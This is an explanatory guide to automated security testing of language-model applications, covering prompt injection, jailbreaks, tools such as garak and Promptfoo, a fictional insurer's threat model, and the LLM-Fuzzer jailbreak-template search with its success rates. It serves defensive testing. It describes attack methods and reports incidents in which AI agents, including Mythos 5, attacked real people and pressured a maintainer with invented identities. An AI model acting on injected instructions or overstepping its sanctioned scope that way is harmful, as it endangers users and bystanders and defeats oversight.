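# Tools for Automated Prompt Fuzzing, Log Capture and Evidence Management in LLM Security Testing

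## What automated LLM security testing involves, and the kinds of tool

Automated security testing of large language models (LLMs) means using a program to send many hostile inputs to a model, or to an application built on one, recording the responses, and working out which attacks succeeded. Organisations do it before they release a chatbot or an AI agent, and again when they change it. It is one part of red teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before real attackers do. People also do red teaming by hand.

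### The application and the ways to attack it

A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies usually build an application around the model instead of giving customers direct access to it. The application usually places a system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, at the start of every conversation. It often includes retrieval, a search step that fetches relevant documents and adds them beside the user's question. It sometimes also has tools, which are functions, such as a database lookup, that the application runs when the model's output calls for them. An application that lets the model make many tool calls in sequence to reach a goal is called an agent.

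A hypothetical insurer runs a claims assistant that retrieves policy documents and the papers that claimants upload. The assistant has one tool that looks up a customer's policy and another that sends email. In each test run, the insurer's testers send 300 attack prompts five times each, which produces 1,500 responses. They do 250 runs a year.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer or operator has forbidden. Suppose the insurer has told the assistant never to guess what a claim will pay. A customer instead asks for a short story in which an adjuster tells a driver with the same damage how much she will get, and the assistant writes one that includes a figure.

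Prompt injection makes an application follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types them into the conversation. For example, a customer tells an insurer's assistant that the company's rules have lapsed and that all answers should now rhyme, and the assistant starts rhyming. In indirect injection, the instructions arrive inside a document, an email, a web page or the result of a tool call. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant with no access to the system hides a line of text in their CV telling the system to approve the CV for interview.

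Rhyming answers are harmless, but the insurer's assistant can also look up policies and send email, and hidden text in a repair invoice might get it to do both for the wrong person. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, which is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. An agent's long-term memory adds to the risk because, as the vendor Respan points out, an injection that writes to it affects every later session that reads from it.

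Prompt injection is possible because a language model does not keep commands and data apart. It receives the system prompt, the customer's message and the invoice as one run of tokens and predicts the next. Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, which developers largely solved with queries that separate commands from data. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection, so operators have to reduce its likelihood and the damage it can do. In August 2026, the practitioners who contribute to the Top 10 list of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, ranked prompt injection first for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded incidents so far, so the ranking rests more on expert judgement than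 on a count of losses.

People use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" loosely. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a free online guide, includes jailbreak attempts in the attack set for its prompt-injection test. A supplier's figure for "prompt injection" may therefore cover both, so it is worth asking the supplier whether it does.

### From crashes to samples

Prompt fuzzing is the automatic generation and variation of inputs to find those that make the target misbehave. The name comes from ordinary software testing. In the late 1980s Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin fed random characters to the standard Unix utilities, and between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or hung. Later fuzzers start from valid inputs, called seeds, alter them, and keep any variant that makes the program run code it had not run before. The method takes little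 effort because testers can recognize a crash without defining correct output, and an input that crashes a program once will usually crash it again.

A successful attack on a language model produces fluent text and no error code, just like any other reply. Testing tools therefore need a detector to check the text for the weakness, and the detector can be wrong. One example in the OWASP AI Exchange guide asks the model for a named person's phone number and uses a detector that looks for any series of digits. At an insurer, this detector would go off every time the assistant quoted a claim number, and it would miss a phone number spelled out in words. The guide also gives a more reliable example, in which the attacker hides instructions in a support ticket and the detector checks whether the application called its password-retrieval tool and then sent data outside. When an attack has effects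 like these, the guide recommends checking for them rather than scanning the model's wording.

The same input can also give different outputs. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random. Each test result is therefore a sample, and a prompt that fails once may work on another attempt. If one of the insurer's prompts succeeds one time in ten, the chance that all five attempts fail is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the testers will more likely than not record that prompt as harmless. OWASP AI Exchange therefore asks testers to repeat their runs and report rates instead of a single pass or fail. It adds that a rare outcome with a severe effect still counts.

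Repeating the prompts solves only part of this problem. The 300 prompts are a non-random selection from an endless number of possible wordings. Sending each one fifty times would establish how the assistant responds to those 300, but not how it responds to any other wording.

### The chain of work

The work runs in six steps: generate, send, capture, judge, preserve, report. At the insurer it would go roughly as follows.

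Testers take some prompts from public collections and write others about insurance claims, because generic attacks are better suited to general-purpose chatbots. They also include ordinary customer questions, since otherwise an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score. A program called a harness then sends the prompts to the target, which is the model, application or agent under test. OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending them through the application's own interface rather than directly to the model, so that the test includes the filters used in production.

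The harness captures each reply. For this assistant, it should also capture the trace, the linked record of every retrieval and tool call behind the reply. Without the trace, a tester could read a refusal and not know that the assistant had already sent the email.

Detectors assess the responses by text matching, with a trained classifier, or with a second language model. This step is automated because there are too many responses for a person to review. At thirty seconds each, a single run would take twelve and a half hours, and a year of runs produces 375,000 responses. The insurer then preserves the important log entries as evidence records, with enough context and protection against tampering that an outsider could check them. It sends the developers a much shorter list of findings, each of which is a confirmed weakness that may rest on dozens of records.

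These steps do not always run strictly in order. Preservation has to start at capture, since testers may want to judge old responses again with a better detector. Some tools also run the chain as a loop, where the verdict on one response shapes the next prompt. A detector error in such a loop makes the count wrong and misdirects the search.

### Kinds of tool

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined 23 red-teaming resources. Eighteen could run tests against a target directly, while the other five could only assist, for instance by producing prompts. CSET arranges the testing tools on a spectrum from benchmark-style tools, which are quick to run but tied to their developers' idea of the threat, to evaluation harnesses, which suit almost any purpose if the team supplies its own data and code. The table below uses finer categories and adds tools for keeping records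 and following up results.

| Category | What goes in | What comes out | Current examples | What it does not do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe scanners | A connection to the target and a choice of probes (packaged tests, each for one kind of weakness) | A pass rate per probe, with a log of prompts and replies | garak | Adapt much to the target's replies |
| Feedback fuzzers | Seeds, ways of altering them, and a detector | Variants that got through | FuzzyAI; GPTFuzzer (research code from 2023) | Work any better than the detector that steers them |
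| Attacker-model frameworks | A goal in plain words, a second model as attacker, and a detector | Whole conversations, with scores | PyRIT, DeepTeam | Show that a target is safe: the attacker model may just be weak |
| Agent test frameworks | Simulated tasks and tools, with planted instructions | Whether the agent did the user's task, and whether it did the attacker's | AgentDojo, Inspect | Cover the operator's own tools and permissions until someone builds them in |
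| Tracing and gateway tools | Test or live traffic | Traces and alerts; a gateway can also block requests | Langfuse, Fiddler AI | Supply a planned set of attacks |
| Evidence stores | Log files and their digital fingerprints | Copies that nobody can quietly alter | Amazon S3 with Object Lock | Check that a log was complete or correct when it went in |
| Finding trackers | Confirmed weaknesses, with links to the evidence | An owner, a deadline and a status for each | DefectDojo, Jira | Test anything |
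| Commercial platforms | Access to the application, and a contract | Managed test runs, dashboards and reports | Mindgard, SPLX | Spare the buyer from checking what they really test |

The rows overlap. Promptfoo, a popular open-source package, belongs in at least two rows because it combines general evaluation with red teaming. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, runs many kinds of evaluation, including tests of agents. Tools in different rows mostly serve different purposes. The training firm 8kSec treats garak, NVIDIA's scanner, as the fast, wide first pass, and Microsoft's PyRIT as the framework for building multi-turn attacks that a fixed list cannot express. A team could sensibly run both.

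Some categories of tool are better maintained than others. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compared ten open-source and six commercial products as of 9 November. Garak, PyRIT and Inspect had all released new versions since the start of September. FuzzyAI had never published a release, and its code had not changed since February. Anyone who wants feedback fuzzing should probably expect to maintain some of the code themselves.

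None of those 16 products is primarily a tracing tool, an evidence store or a finding tracker. Guides to "red teaming tools" tend to cover the tools that attack and score, so newcomers have to find the other kinds on their own. More than half of the testing tools that CSET examined used AI scorers, but it saw none with explicit infrastructure for people to score responses.

Commercial tools are the hardest to judge from outside. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, many buyers cannot tell whether a supplier tests how a real system behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. OWASP has published criteria for spotting the second kind, which it calls "jailbreak-only" offerings.

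### OWASP's two maps of the same ground

OWASP divides the field differently, and has done so twice. Its *AI Security Solutions Landscape For AI and Agentic Red Teaming Q2 2026* (2026) came out in April. *Three Landscapes, One Security Shift* (Modalavalasa, 2026) describes it as OWASP's first landscape for red teaming. Modalavalasa contributes to the OWASP project and works for Straiker, a vendor listed in the landscape. The landscape's taxonomy sorts capabilities by team (red attacks, blue defends, and purple is the two working together) and by stage in the life of an AI system.

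OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, the online directory that accompanies this landscape and its two sister documents, groups products into nine stages: scope and plan, augment and fine-tune data, develop and experiment, test and evaluate, release, deploy, operate, monitor, and govern. Test and evaluate has the most entries (110) and release the fewest (23). These counts cover all three landscapes, so they include firewalls and access-control products; only 39 entries carry the red-teaming label. The nine counts add up to 568, but the directory has fewer than 300 entries, so the average product appears under about two stages and a stage label is a weak guide to what a product does.

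The lifecycle groups tools more broadly than the table does. Scanners, fuzzers, attacker-model frameworks and agent test frameworks fall mainly under "test and evaluate", though a team might also run any of them during development or against a live system. Tracing and gateway tools fit under "operate and monitor". Evidence stores and finding trackers come closest to "govern", the stage where *The OWASP AI Red Teaming Landscape* (Dror, 2026), written for the vendor Lasso, puts audit trails and executive reports. The lifecycle also covers things the table leaves out, such as poisoned training data and the firewalls that protect a running system. It suits someone auditing a whole security programme but offers little help in choosing between garak and PyRIT.

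The other map is the GenAI Red Teaming Manual, which OWASP opened for public comment in mid-2026. An earlier guide had split the subject by what testers examine: OWASP's *Red Teaming* page gives its four areas as model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment and runtime behaviour analysis. The Manual follows the course of an attack, in eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a vendor that contributed to it, describes them:

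1. Planning and scoping: objectives, skills and rules of engagement.
2. Reconnaissance and fingerprinting, for example inferring which family a model belongs to from the way it refuses.
3. Surface mapping: every point where someone could reach or influence the system.
4. Exploitation, the attacks themselves.
5. Persistence and escalation: whether a compromise outlives the chat session, and whether it opens up restricted actions.
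6. Post-exploitation and impact: what data got out, and how serious that is.
7. Evaluation and reporting, with attack success rates and false-positive rates.
8. Post-engagement and remediation, where each confirmed exploit becomes a regression test and a monitoring rule.

The first three phases prepare for the attacks, though one of their tasks, fingerprinting, involves sending the target some prompts to see how it refuses. A scanner does little of this preparation for its user. Generating and sending attack prompts belong mainly to the fourth phase. A tool that only sends single prompts to a bare model is inadequate for the fifth, because a bare model has no memory to corrupt and no permissions to exceed. Judging and reporting belong mostly to the seventh.

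NeuralTrust's description has no separate phase for capturing and preserving evidence. NeuralTrust does call for reproducible scoring and auditable testing, and both depend on keeping the prompts, replies and settings. A team that planned its work from the eight headings alone could easily reach the seventh with a success rate but no records to support it.

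## Deciding what to test and connecting the tools to it

Before choosing any prompts, testers have to decide where to attach the harness. It can send prompts to the bare model through the provider's interface, to the finished application, or to an agent whose tool calls the testers can watch. Palo Alto Networks' commercial red-teaming product offers the same three kinds of target.

### Where to attach

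The bare model is the easiest to reach, since testers need little more than an account with the provider. Testing it shows how easily jailbreaks work on it, which helps a company compare models before it builds anything. But the bare model lacks the application's filters, retrieval and tools, so the results can overstate or understate the application's risk. The application's input filter may block a prompt that works on the bare model, while a model that refused every attack testers typed may still follow instructions hidden in an invoice.

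The application's own endpoint includes those parts. OWASP AI Exchange adds that the model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration should match production. But the harness still receives only the reply, not the actions behind it.

Tests for indirect injection need their own entry point, because the attack text has to arrive by the same route as a real document. OWASP AI Exchange recommends planting the text in a document, uploading it through the real process, and confirming that a search retrieves the text before testing whether the model follows it. Without that check, a harmless result could simply mean that the model never received the text. The Exchange also suggests planting attacks in documents that should rank low in the search, since retrieval sometimes returns unexpected passages.

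Testers have to connect to the agent and its tools to find out what an assistant did rather than what it wrote. They either read the trace or replace the tools with their own versions. Connecting this way takes the most work, and agent test frameworks exist partly to reduce it.

Testers can run two further checks without the model. They can send forged tool calls straight to the layer that is supposed to enforce permissions, and they can query the document search with different customers' logins. If the search returns a passage that the customer has no right to read, OWASP AI Exchange counts that as a failure even if the model then declines to use it. These checks are quick because ordinary permission code normally gives the same answer every time, so testers don't have to repeat them five times and report a rate. They also expose rules that exist only in the system prompt, where an injected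 instruction can override them.

### A threat model for the claims assistant

A threat model describes the system, the people who might misuse it, the weakness they would exploit and the harm that would follow. CSET treats it as the basis of the whole exercise because it determines which tests are in scope and what counts as a harmful output. In one of CSET's examples, an office assistant can read and send email and access private company data, and the threat is an attacker who hides instructions that make the assistant send the data out.

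The fictional insurer's assistant faces much the same threat. Customers must log in to the customer portal to use it, and it should retrieve uploaded documents only from the customer's own claim. It may email the address on the customer's file, but a claims handler must approve any other address.

The insurer worries about two kinds of attacker. One is a logged-in customer who wants someone else's details or a promise of money. The other is an outsider, such as a dishonest repair shop, whose invoice an innocent customer uploads. Staff with database access and tampering with the model's training are real risks too, but this test leaves them out, and the test plan should state that. The threat model gives four failures to look for:

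| Failure | What would show it |
|---|---|
| A reply contains another customer's data | Text planted in that customer's record appears in the reply |
| The assistant looks up a policy that does not belong to the logged-in customer | The policy number in the tool call |
| It emails an address that is not on the customer's file, without approval | The address on the captured email, and no approval in the handler's queue |
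| It predicts what a claim will pay | A judge model or a person reading the reply |

The lookup counts as a failure even if the assistant never repeats what it found.

Many tools need this information in their settings. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* describes a "purpose" setting, which states what the application does, who uses it, and which data it may and may not access. Promptfoo uses this description both to write attacks and to grade the replies, so a mistake in it can affect both. If the insurer left out that handlers can approve other addresses, the grader could mark an approved email as a breach. Promptfoo also accepts custom policies, and recommends that each cover one rule and name any exception. The insurer's email rule would fit that format.

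### Adapters, logins and conversations

An adapter is the code that puts a prompt into the form the application expects and extracts the reply from the response. For a simple web interface, it may be a few lines of configuration. Promptfoo's *HTTP/HTTPS API* page describes a template with a placeholder for the prompt and an expression that extracts the reply. If testers leave out the expression, the tool passes on the entire response, and a detector that looks for long numbers would then flag every timestamp in it.

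For applications that need more than that, Promptfoo also accepts a Python script as an adapter, and the script can make any number of requests. Promptfoo's *Browser Provider* can drive a real web browser, for instance to get through a single sign-on page, but Promptfoo advises trying the simpler adapters first. For chatbots that stream their replies in pieces, Promptfoo's *Connecting to Targets* suggests setting up an alternative endpoint that returns the whole message at once.

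The harness also needs its own accounts. The insurer would create at least two fake customer accounts, so that the harness can use one to try to obtain the other's data, and a fake handler account to test approvals. Promptfoo can generate a separate set of tests for each role, with its own login session and description of what that role may do.

A tool that runs attacks over several messages must be set up to match how the application stores the conversation. Some applications keep the history themselves and expect only the newest message, while others expect the full transcript each time. Promptfoo's *Session Management* describes a setting for each, with the full transcript as the default. If the tool sends only the newest message to an application that keeps no history, the application receives a gradual attack as unconnected fragments and looks safer than it is. Testers should also check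 that multi-turn attacks are switched on, because Palo Alto Networks' product does not run them by default, according to its *Multi-Turn Conversations*.

Each of the five attempts at a prompt should start in a fresh session. Otherwise the second attempt continues a conversation in which the assistant has already refused once, and the five are no longer separate samples. Any long-term memory needs clearing between attempts for the same reason. Caching causes a similar problem, because five copies of one cached reply count as a single sample. Promptfoo's web adapter records whether a response came from a cache.

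Rate limits cap how many requests a client may send in a given time. At one request every two seconds, the insurer's 1,500 single-message requests would take 50 minutes. Promptfoo suggests adding an identifying header to each request and exempting that header from the limit. ZAP's *Automation Guide*, written for a conventional web security scanner, suggests the same for firewalls. The exemption should cover only the rate limit, because if it also switches off the filters that inspect prompts, the test no longer covers the application customers use.

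### Fake records and marker strings

The test database should contain only invented customers. Each record should carry a marker string, a random value that appears nowhere else, so that finding it in a reply proves where the data came from. A claim reference of twelve random letters and digits has nearly five quintillion possible values, so the model will not produce one by chance.

Markers work best when they look like ordinary data. An assistant might never quote a strange code in a notes field, but it is more likely to quote a claim reference. Separate markers in the policy record, the uploaded papers and the system prompt show which of the three leaked. Using new markers for every run prevents confusion with text from earlier runs that remains in a log or in the assistant's memory.

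Two mistakes make markers unreliable. If the attack prompt contains the reference, a reply that repeats it is not evidence of a leak. The marker may also be missing from the reply because nobody loaded the record properly. The insurer can rule that out by first logging in as the second fake customer, asking for that customer's own claim and checking that the reference appears. OWASP AI Exchange says more broadly that testers should confirm that controls work in normal use before attacking them, because otherwise they cannot tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked.

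Data can also leak without the marker appearing in the response. The assistant could describe another customer's accident in its own words, or spell the reference backwards at the attacker's request. The insurer therefore still needs detectors that analyze the meaning of responses.

### Errors that look like refusals

When an attack fails, the model may have refused or a filter may have blocked the prompt. Or the test may have broken because the login expired or the server was overloaded. A detector that searches for leaked data finds none in any of these cases.

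Suppose the insurer's login token expires after 600 of the 1,500 responses, and 60 attacks have succeeded by then. The true success rate is 10%, but a harness that counts the 900 login errors as failed attacks reports 4%, which makes the assistant look safer than it is.

Promptfoo's web adapter accepts every HTTP status code (the number a server returns to report success or an error) unless testers set a rule, so an error page can reach the detector as if it were a reply. ZAP's guide recommends monitoring the number of login failures and logged-out sessions, but acting only when the count is high, because a few are normal.

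Filter blocks should count as failed attacks, because the filter is part of the defence. They should have a separate label, since the model might have complied without the filter. Promptfoo's adapter can read this label from the response if the application supplies it. The success rate should exclude infrastructure errors. The harness should rerun the affected prompts and report how many errors remain.

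The remaining errors should be checked by hand. The default timeout in garak's adapter for web interfaces is 20 seconds, and an attack that sends an agent through a long series of tool calls could easily take longer. Discarding every attempt that timed out could remove some of the most successful attacks from the results.

Automatic retries can repeat an action the assistant has already taken. Promptfoo retries up to four times after rate limiting, server errors and network failures. If the connection drops just after the assistant has sent an email, the retry may send a second one, leaving the testers with two emails but only one recorded response. An identifier on every attempt lets them match each email to the attempt that sent it.

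### Permission to test

The insurer's testers need written authorisation from whoever owns the system. It should list the systems, accounts and dates, the kinds of attack allowed, what is off limits, and whom to call. The test also touches systems owned by the insurer's cloud host and email supplier, which may have their own rules.

The model providers do too, and there may be several: one behind the assistant, one supplying the attacker model and one supplying the judge. Promptfoo warns that some providers, including Anthropic, may disable an account for generating harmful test cases, and it recommends its default OpenAI model instead. This recommendation is not permission from OpenAI. The insurer should read each provider's current terms for the exact use it plans, ask in writing where they are unclear, and file a dated copy with the authorisation. It should also run the tests from a separate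 account, so that a suspension does not take the live assistant down.

Testing may also send data outside the organization. By default, Promptfoo uses an OpenAI model to write attacks and grade replies, and if the user has no OpenAI key, it sends the requests through its own servers. The replies it grades are the most likely to contain leaked records, which is another reason to use fake customer records. Users can generate attacks on their own machines instead, though according to Promptfoo the quality is then generally low.

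### Containing the test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise for AI agents on a simulated network. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

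AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, but telling them might not have helped. In October, it published a follow-up study that replayed the incident with edited information. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 attacked no less often when the edits made clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. AISI's *Blog* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

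A model under test can also have internet access by accident. Anthropic (2026) examined four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. Every prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. When Anthropic replayed one incident with added hints that the attack was unauthorised, the model involved, Claude Opus 4.7, went ahead significantly less often. Stating the scope in the prompt is therefore worth doing, but it cannot replace blocking network access.

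The insurer's assistant has no instructions to hack anything, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. An attacker model with tools and an open-ended goal is closer to these cases. The more mundane danger with the assistant is that a successful injection test will send an email to a real person if the email tool is live.

The insurer should therefore replace the email tool with a stub. This stand-in records the address and text, sends nothing, and returns the usual success message. The policy lookup can run its real code on the fake database. The stub does not test the real email tool's permission checks, so the testers need to send forged calls to those checks separately, with delivery switched off.

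The network around the harness and the test copy of the application should allow connections only to a short list of addresses, such as the model provider's. Settings inside the testing tool are not enough. Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions* page warns that its offline settings "are not a network firewall". Before each run, a script in each environment should try to reach an address that is not on the list and cancel the run if the connection succeeds.

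Someone also needs the authority and the means to stop a run by revoking the test accounts and cutting the connection. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, and the alert came on 28 July, from general security monitoring rather than from monitoring of the test itself. The insurer's harness should therefore stop automatically when it detects a blocked outgoing connection or signs of real customer data. The second check is simple if all the fake policy numbers start with a prefix that the insurer never uses for real policies, because the harness can then stop at any policy number without that prefix. The assistant will sometimes make up a number and halt a run unnecessarily, but the testers will lose only a few minutes.

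## Scanners and fuzzers: fixed prompts, variations and feedback loops

Once the fake accounts, email stub and network limits are in place, the insurer can start sending attacks. The simplest tools don't use a second model to converse with the target, though some use one to reword prompts. A probe scanner sends prepared prompts and counts how many work. A feedback fuzzer uses the result of each attempt to choose the next one.

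### One garak run, step by step

NVIDIA's scanner garak has more than 190 probes as of version 0.18.0, for weaknesses ranging from jailbreaks to software packages that the model invents. Its vocabulary can confuse newcomers. In garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, a "generator" is the connection to the target, not a tool for generating attacks, and an "attempt" is one prompt together with all the replies to it.

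Suppose the insurer picks a probe with 30 prompts, each of which hides an instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The run goes like this:

1. The harness reads the settings, loads the probe and looks up the detectors that the probe's author chose for it.
2. The probe creates 30 attempts, one for each prompt.
3. If the tester has switched on any buffs, they change the prompts. A buff is a transformation such as lowercasing, paraphrasing or translation. It can return several versions of a prompt, so three paraphrases of each would turn 30 attempts into 90.
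4. The generator sends each prompt five times by default and stores the replies in the attempt. Thirty attempts produce 150 replies, and 90 produce 450.
5. The detectors check every reply, each for a single kind of failure.
6. An evaluator counts the passes and failures for each pair of probe and detector. Garak then prints a figure such as 840/840, meaning that all 840 replies seemed fine.

In an example from garak's introduction, an early ChatGPT model is much more susceptible to encoded instructions than an older, weaker model, on which only two of the encodings work. This is probably because a model has to decode an instruction before it can follow it. A model can therefore score well on this probe simply because it can't decode the instructions.

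The lowercasing buff would scramble all 30 prompts in the example, because Base64 distinguishes capital letters from small ones, and the assistant would appear to resist an attack that it never received. Another buff translates prompts into languages with little training data, where safety training may be weaker. According to garak, it uses the translation service DeepL, so the prompts leave the insurer's network. The buff also translates the reply back, since a detector that looks for English phrases would otherwise miss a harmful answer in Zulu.

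garak's default harness checks each probe's replies with only that probe's own detectors, so if a probe for insults made the assistant reveal another customer's claim reference, garak would check the reply for insults and miss the leak. garak's *Managing it* describes a second harness, `pxd`, which runs every chosen detector on the replies to every chosen probe. The insurer could use it to search every reply for the marker strings without sending more requests to the target, because the detectors work on replies that garak has already collected.

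Garak reports one percentage for each probe, however many prompts the probe contains. The maintainers therefore ask contributors for a decent number of varied prompts, and garak's *Writing a Probe* suggests a minimum of thirty. If all 190 probes had thirty prompts each, running them would produce 28,500 replies, 19 times as many as the insurer's usual run, and take almost 16 hours at one request every two seconds. Garak's default scan leaves out some probes, but the insurer would still do better to select probes that fit its threat model.

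The insurer should also write its own probes. In the simplest case, a new probe is a short Python class with a list of prompts, a goal and the name of a detector, and garak's existing code does the rest. The insurer could write 30 prompts that try to get a payout figure. The detector is harder to write, because garak has no built-in rule that "you should get about £2,000" is a violation for this insurer.

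### Scanning by intent

Most garak probes pair one attack technique with one kind of bad behaviour. For example, a role-play probe may try only to extract software keys, although the same role-play might also produce hate speech. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a newer mode that separates the technique from the intent, the behaviour the attacker wants. Each intent has a code and a short request, and a special kind of probe applies its technique to every request the tester selects. The report then shows which techniques worked for which intents.

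This mode also introduces a baseline, which checks whether the model shows the behaviour when someone simply asks for it, before any attack is tested. The garak developers call the result the model's policy. If the insurer's assistant gives a payout figure to any customer who asks politely, then a jailbreak that gets the same figure hasn't bypassed a restriction. The assistant's developers would need to fix its ordinary behaviour before worrying about role-play.

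The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten techniques and ten intents make 100 pairs, so with 30 prompts per pair and five replies per prompt, a scan produces 15,000 replies. Some intents have no detector yet, and a setting controls whether garak runs them anyway. If the tester selects no intents, garak uses its whole safety branch, which includes categories such as toxicity and illegal activity. A business rule about claim payments would need its own entry. Garak's documentation described the feature as "experimental and incomplete as of July 2026", so the insurer should probably not build a release gate on it yet.

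### The loop in LLM-Fuzzer

A scanner's ordinary probes send a fixed set of prompts, even if the first hundred fail. In *LLM-Fuzzer*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that adapts its prompts based on earlier results. They first released it in 2023 as GPTFuzzer, and several later fuzzers follow the same design.

Its seeds are jailbreak templates, texts with a placeholder for a forbidden question. The fuzzer picks a template, asks a language model to alter it, fills the placeholder with one or more questions and sends the result to the target. A judge scores the replies. If it counts at least one as a success, the fuzzer adds the new template to the pool, where it can be picked and altered again.

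The pool forms a family tree. The original seeds sit just below the root, and each successful variant hangs below the template it came from. In simplified form, the loop is:

```
while the query budget lasts:
    node = root
    path = [root]

    while node has children:
        node = the child with the highest score
        add node to path
        with probability p, stop here

    new_template = mutate(node)
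    replies = send(new_template filled with each question)
    reward = share of replies the judge marks as successful

    if reward > 0:
        reward = max(reward - a * length(path), b)
        add new_template to the tree, below node

    for each template in path:
        visits = visits + 1
        total_reward = total_reward + reward
        update its score
```

The score comes from a standard formula for balancing two aims, using what has worked and trying what is still unfamiliar:

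score = r/n + √(2 ln N / n)

Here *r* is a template's total reward, *n* is the number of times the fuzzer has visited it, and *N* is the number of visits to its parent. The first term is the average reward. The second is large for templates with few visits and shrinks each time the fuzzer returns to them.

Yu and colleagues changed the usual tree search in two ways. An ordinary search always continues to the end of a branch, so it never alters a template that already has children. Theirs can stop earlier, with probability *p* = 0.1. They also subtract a penalty from the reward for each level of depth (*a* = 0.1), which makes the fuzzer less likely to keep refining one family of templates. Successes always receive a minimum reward of *b* = 0.2, however large the penalty.

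The model can alter templates in five ways: writing a new one in a similar style, blending two, adding context at the start, shortening the text or rephrasing every sentence. Traditional fuzzers flip bits or swap bytes, but Yu and colleagues expected this to turn a persuasive paragraph into nonsense. They used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the templates and set it to sample words at random, so the same instruction could produce a different template each time.

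### Two rounds by hand

Suppose the insurer starts with three templates, A, B and C, and ten different requests for a payout figure. The fuzzer has already tried each template once without success, so the root has three visits and each template has one visit and no reward. All three templates have the same score, √(2 ln 3), or about 1.48, and the fuzzer breaks ties by taking the first, which is A.

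In round one, it picks A and has the model rephrase it as a new template, D. The harness inserts the ten requests into D, and the assistant gives a figure in six of the ten replies, so the reward is 0.6. The path contains the root and A, so the penalty is 0.2 and the final reward is 0.4. D joins the tree below A. The root now has four visits and A has two, so A's score is 0.4/2 + √(2 ln 4 / 2), or 1.38.

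A has just produced a good result, but its score has fallen below the 1.48 of B and C because the fuzzer has now visited it twice. The fuzzer therefore picks B in round two. The model shortens B into E, which fails on all ten requests. The harness discards E, and B's score falls to √(2 ln 5 / 2), or 1.27.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the start | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Score after round one | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
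| Score after round two | 1.38 | 1.27 | 1.48 |

C is next. If it also fails, its score drops to 1.34 and the fuzzer returns to A. From A, the fuzzer has a 90% chance of going on to D and a 10% chance of altering A again. In the two rounds, it has sent 20 prompts and found one promising template, and it may still try the others.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Yu and colleagues collected 77 templates that people had shared online, then chose 100 harmful questions that neither GPT-3.5 nor Llama-2-7B-Chat answered with any of the templates. A scanner limited to those templates and questions would have found no failures in either model.

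In the first experiment, the fuzzer had up to 500 queries to find a working template for each question. In the second, it had 50,000 queries to find templates that worked on many questions at once. As it sent every new template with all 100 questions, this was enough for 500 new templates. The results are averages over five runs:

| | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a working template, out of 100 | 96.85 | 90 |
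| Average queries per question | 225 | 345 |
| Success rate of the best single template | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| Questions that at least one of the best five templates unlocked | 93.1% | 85.0% |

The cost per question was about five cents for GPT-3.5 and six for Llama-2.

Some of the improvement in the first experiment could come from making so many attempts. That can't explain the second experiment, in which one template worked on 89 questions where all the original templates had failed. The figure of 89 is probably a little high, because Yu and colleagues used the same 100 questions to pick the best of many templates and to report its score.

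A further test used 100 new questions and 12 other models. The fuzzer first spent 150,000 queries developing templates against three models together. The best five templates unlocked more than 80% of the questions on seven of the 12 new models, and did worst on Google's Gemini 1.0. All of these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current one would do. The more lasting result is that a target can resist every prompt on a list and still be vulnerable to close variations of those prompts.

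The paper also compares ways of choosing seeds. Against Llama-2, the best template reached 34% when the fuzzer chose seeds at random and 29% when it took them in turn. A simpler scoring rule called UCB, which balances reward and novelty in the same way but has no family tree, reached 54%. The full method reached 58%, and its result varied by about three percentage points between runs. Most of the improvement therefore came from feedback rather than from the refinements to the tree. Removing any one of the five mutations also had a small effect, lowering the best template's rate by two to six points. A team that wants to build its own fuzzer could reasonably start with UCB. *Isolated but Exposed*, a July 2026 paper on attacks against the memory of AI agents, describes LLM-Fuzzer's own loop as using a UCB rule.

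### How judge errors spread through the loop

LLM-Fuzzer's judge is a small classifier. Four researchers spent about three days labelling 7,700 replies, then trained the classifier on 80% of the replies and checked it on the rest. It was right about 96% of the time and wrongly marked 2.7% of harmless replies as successes.

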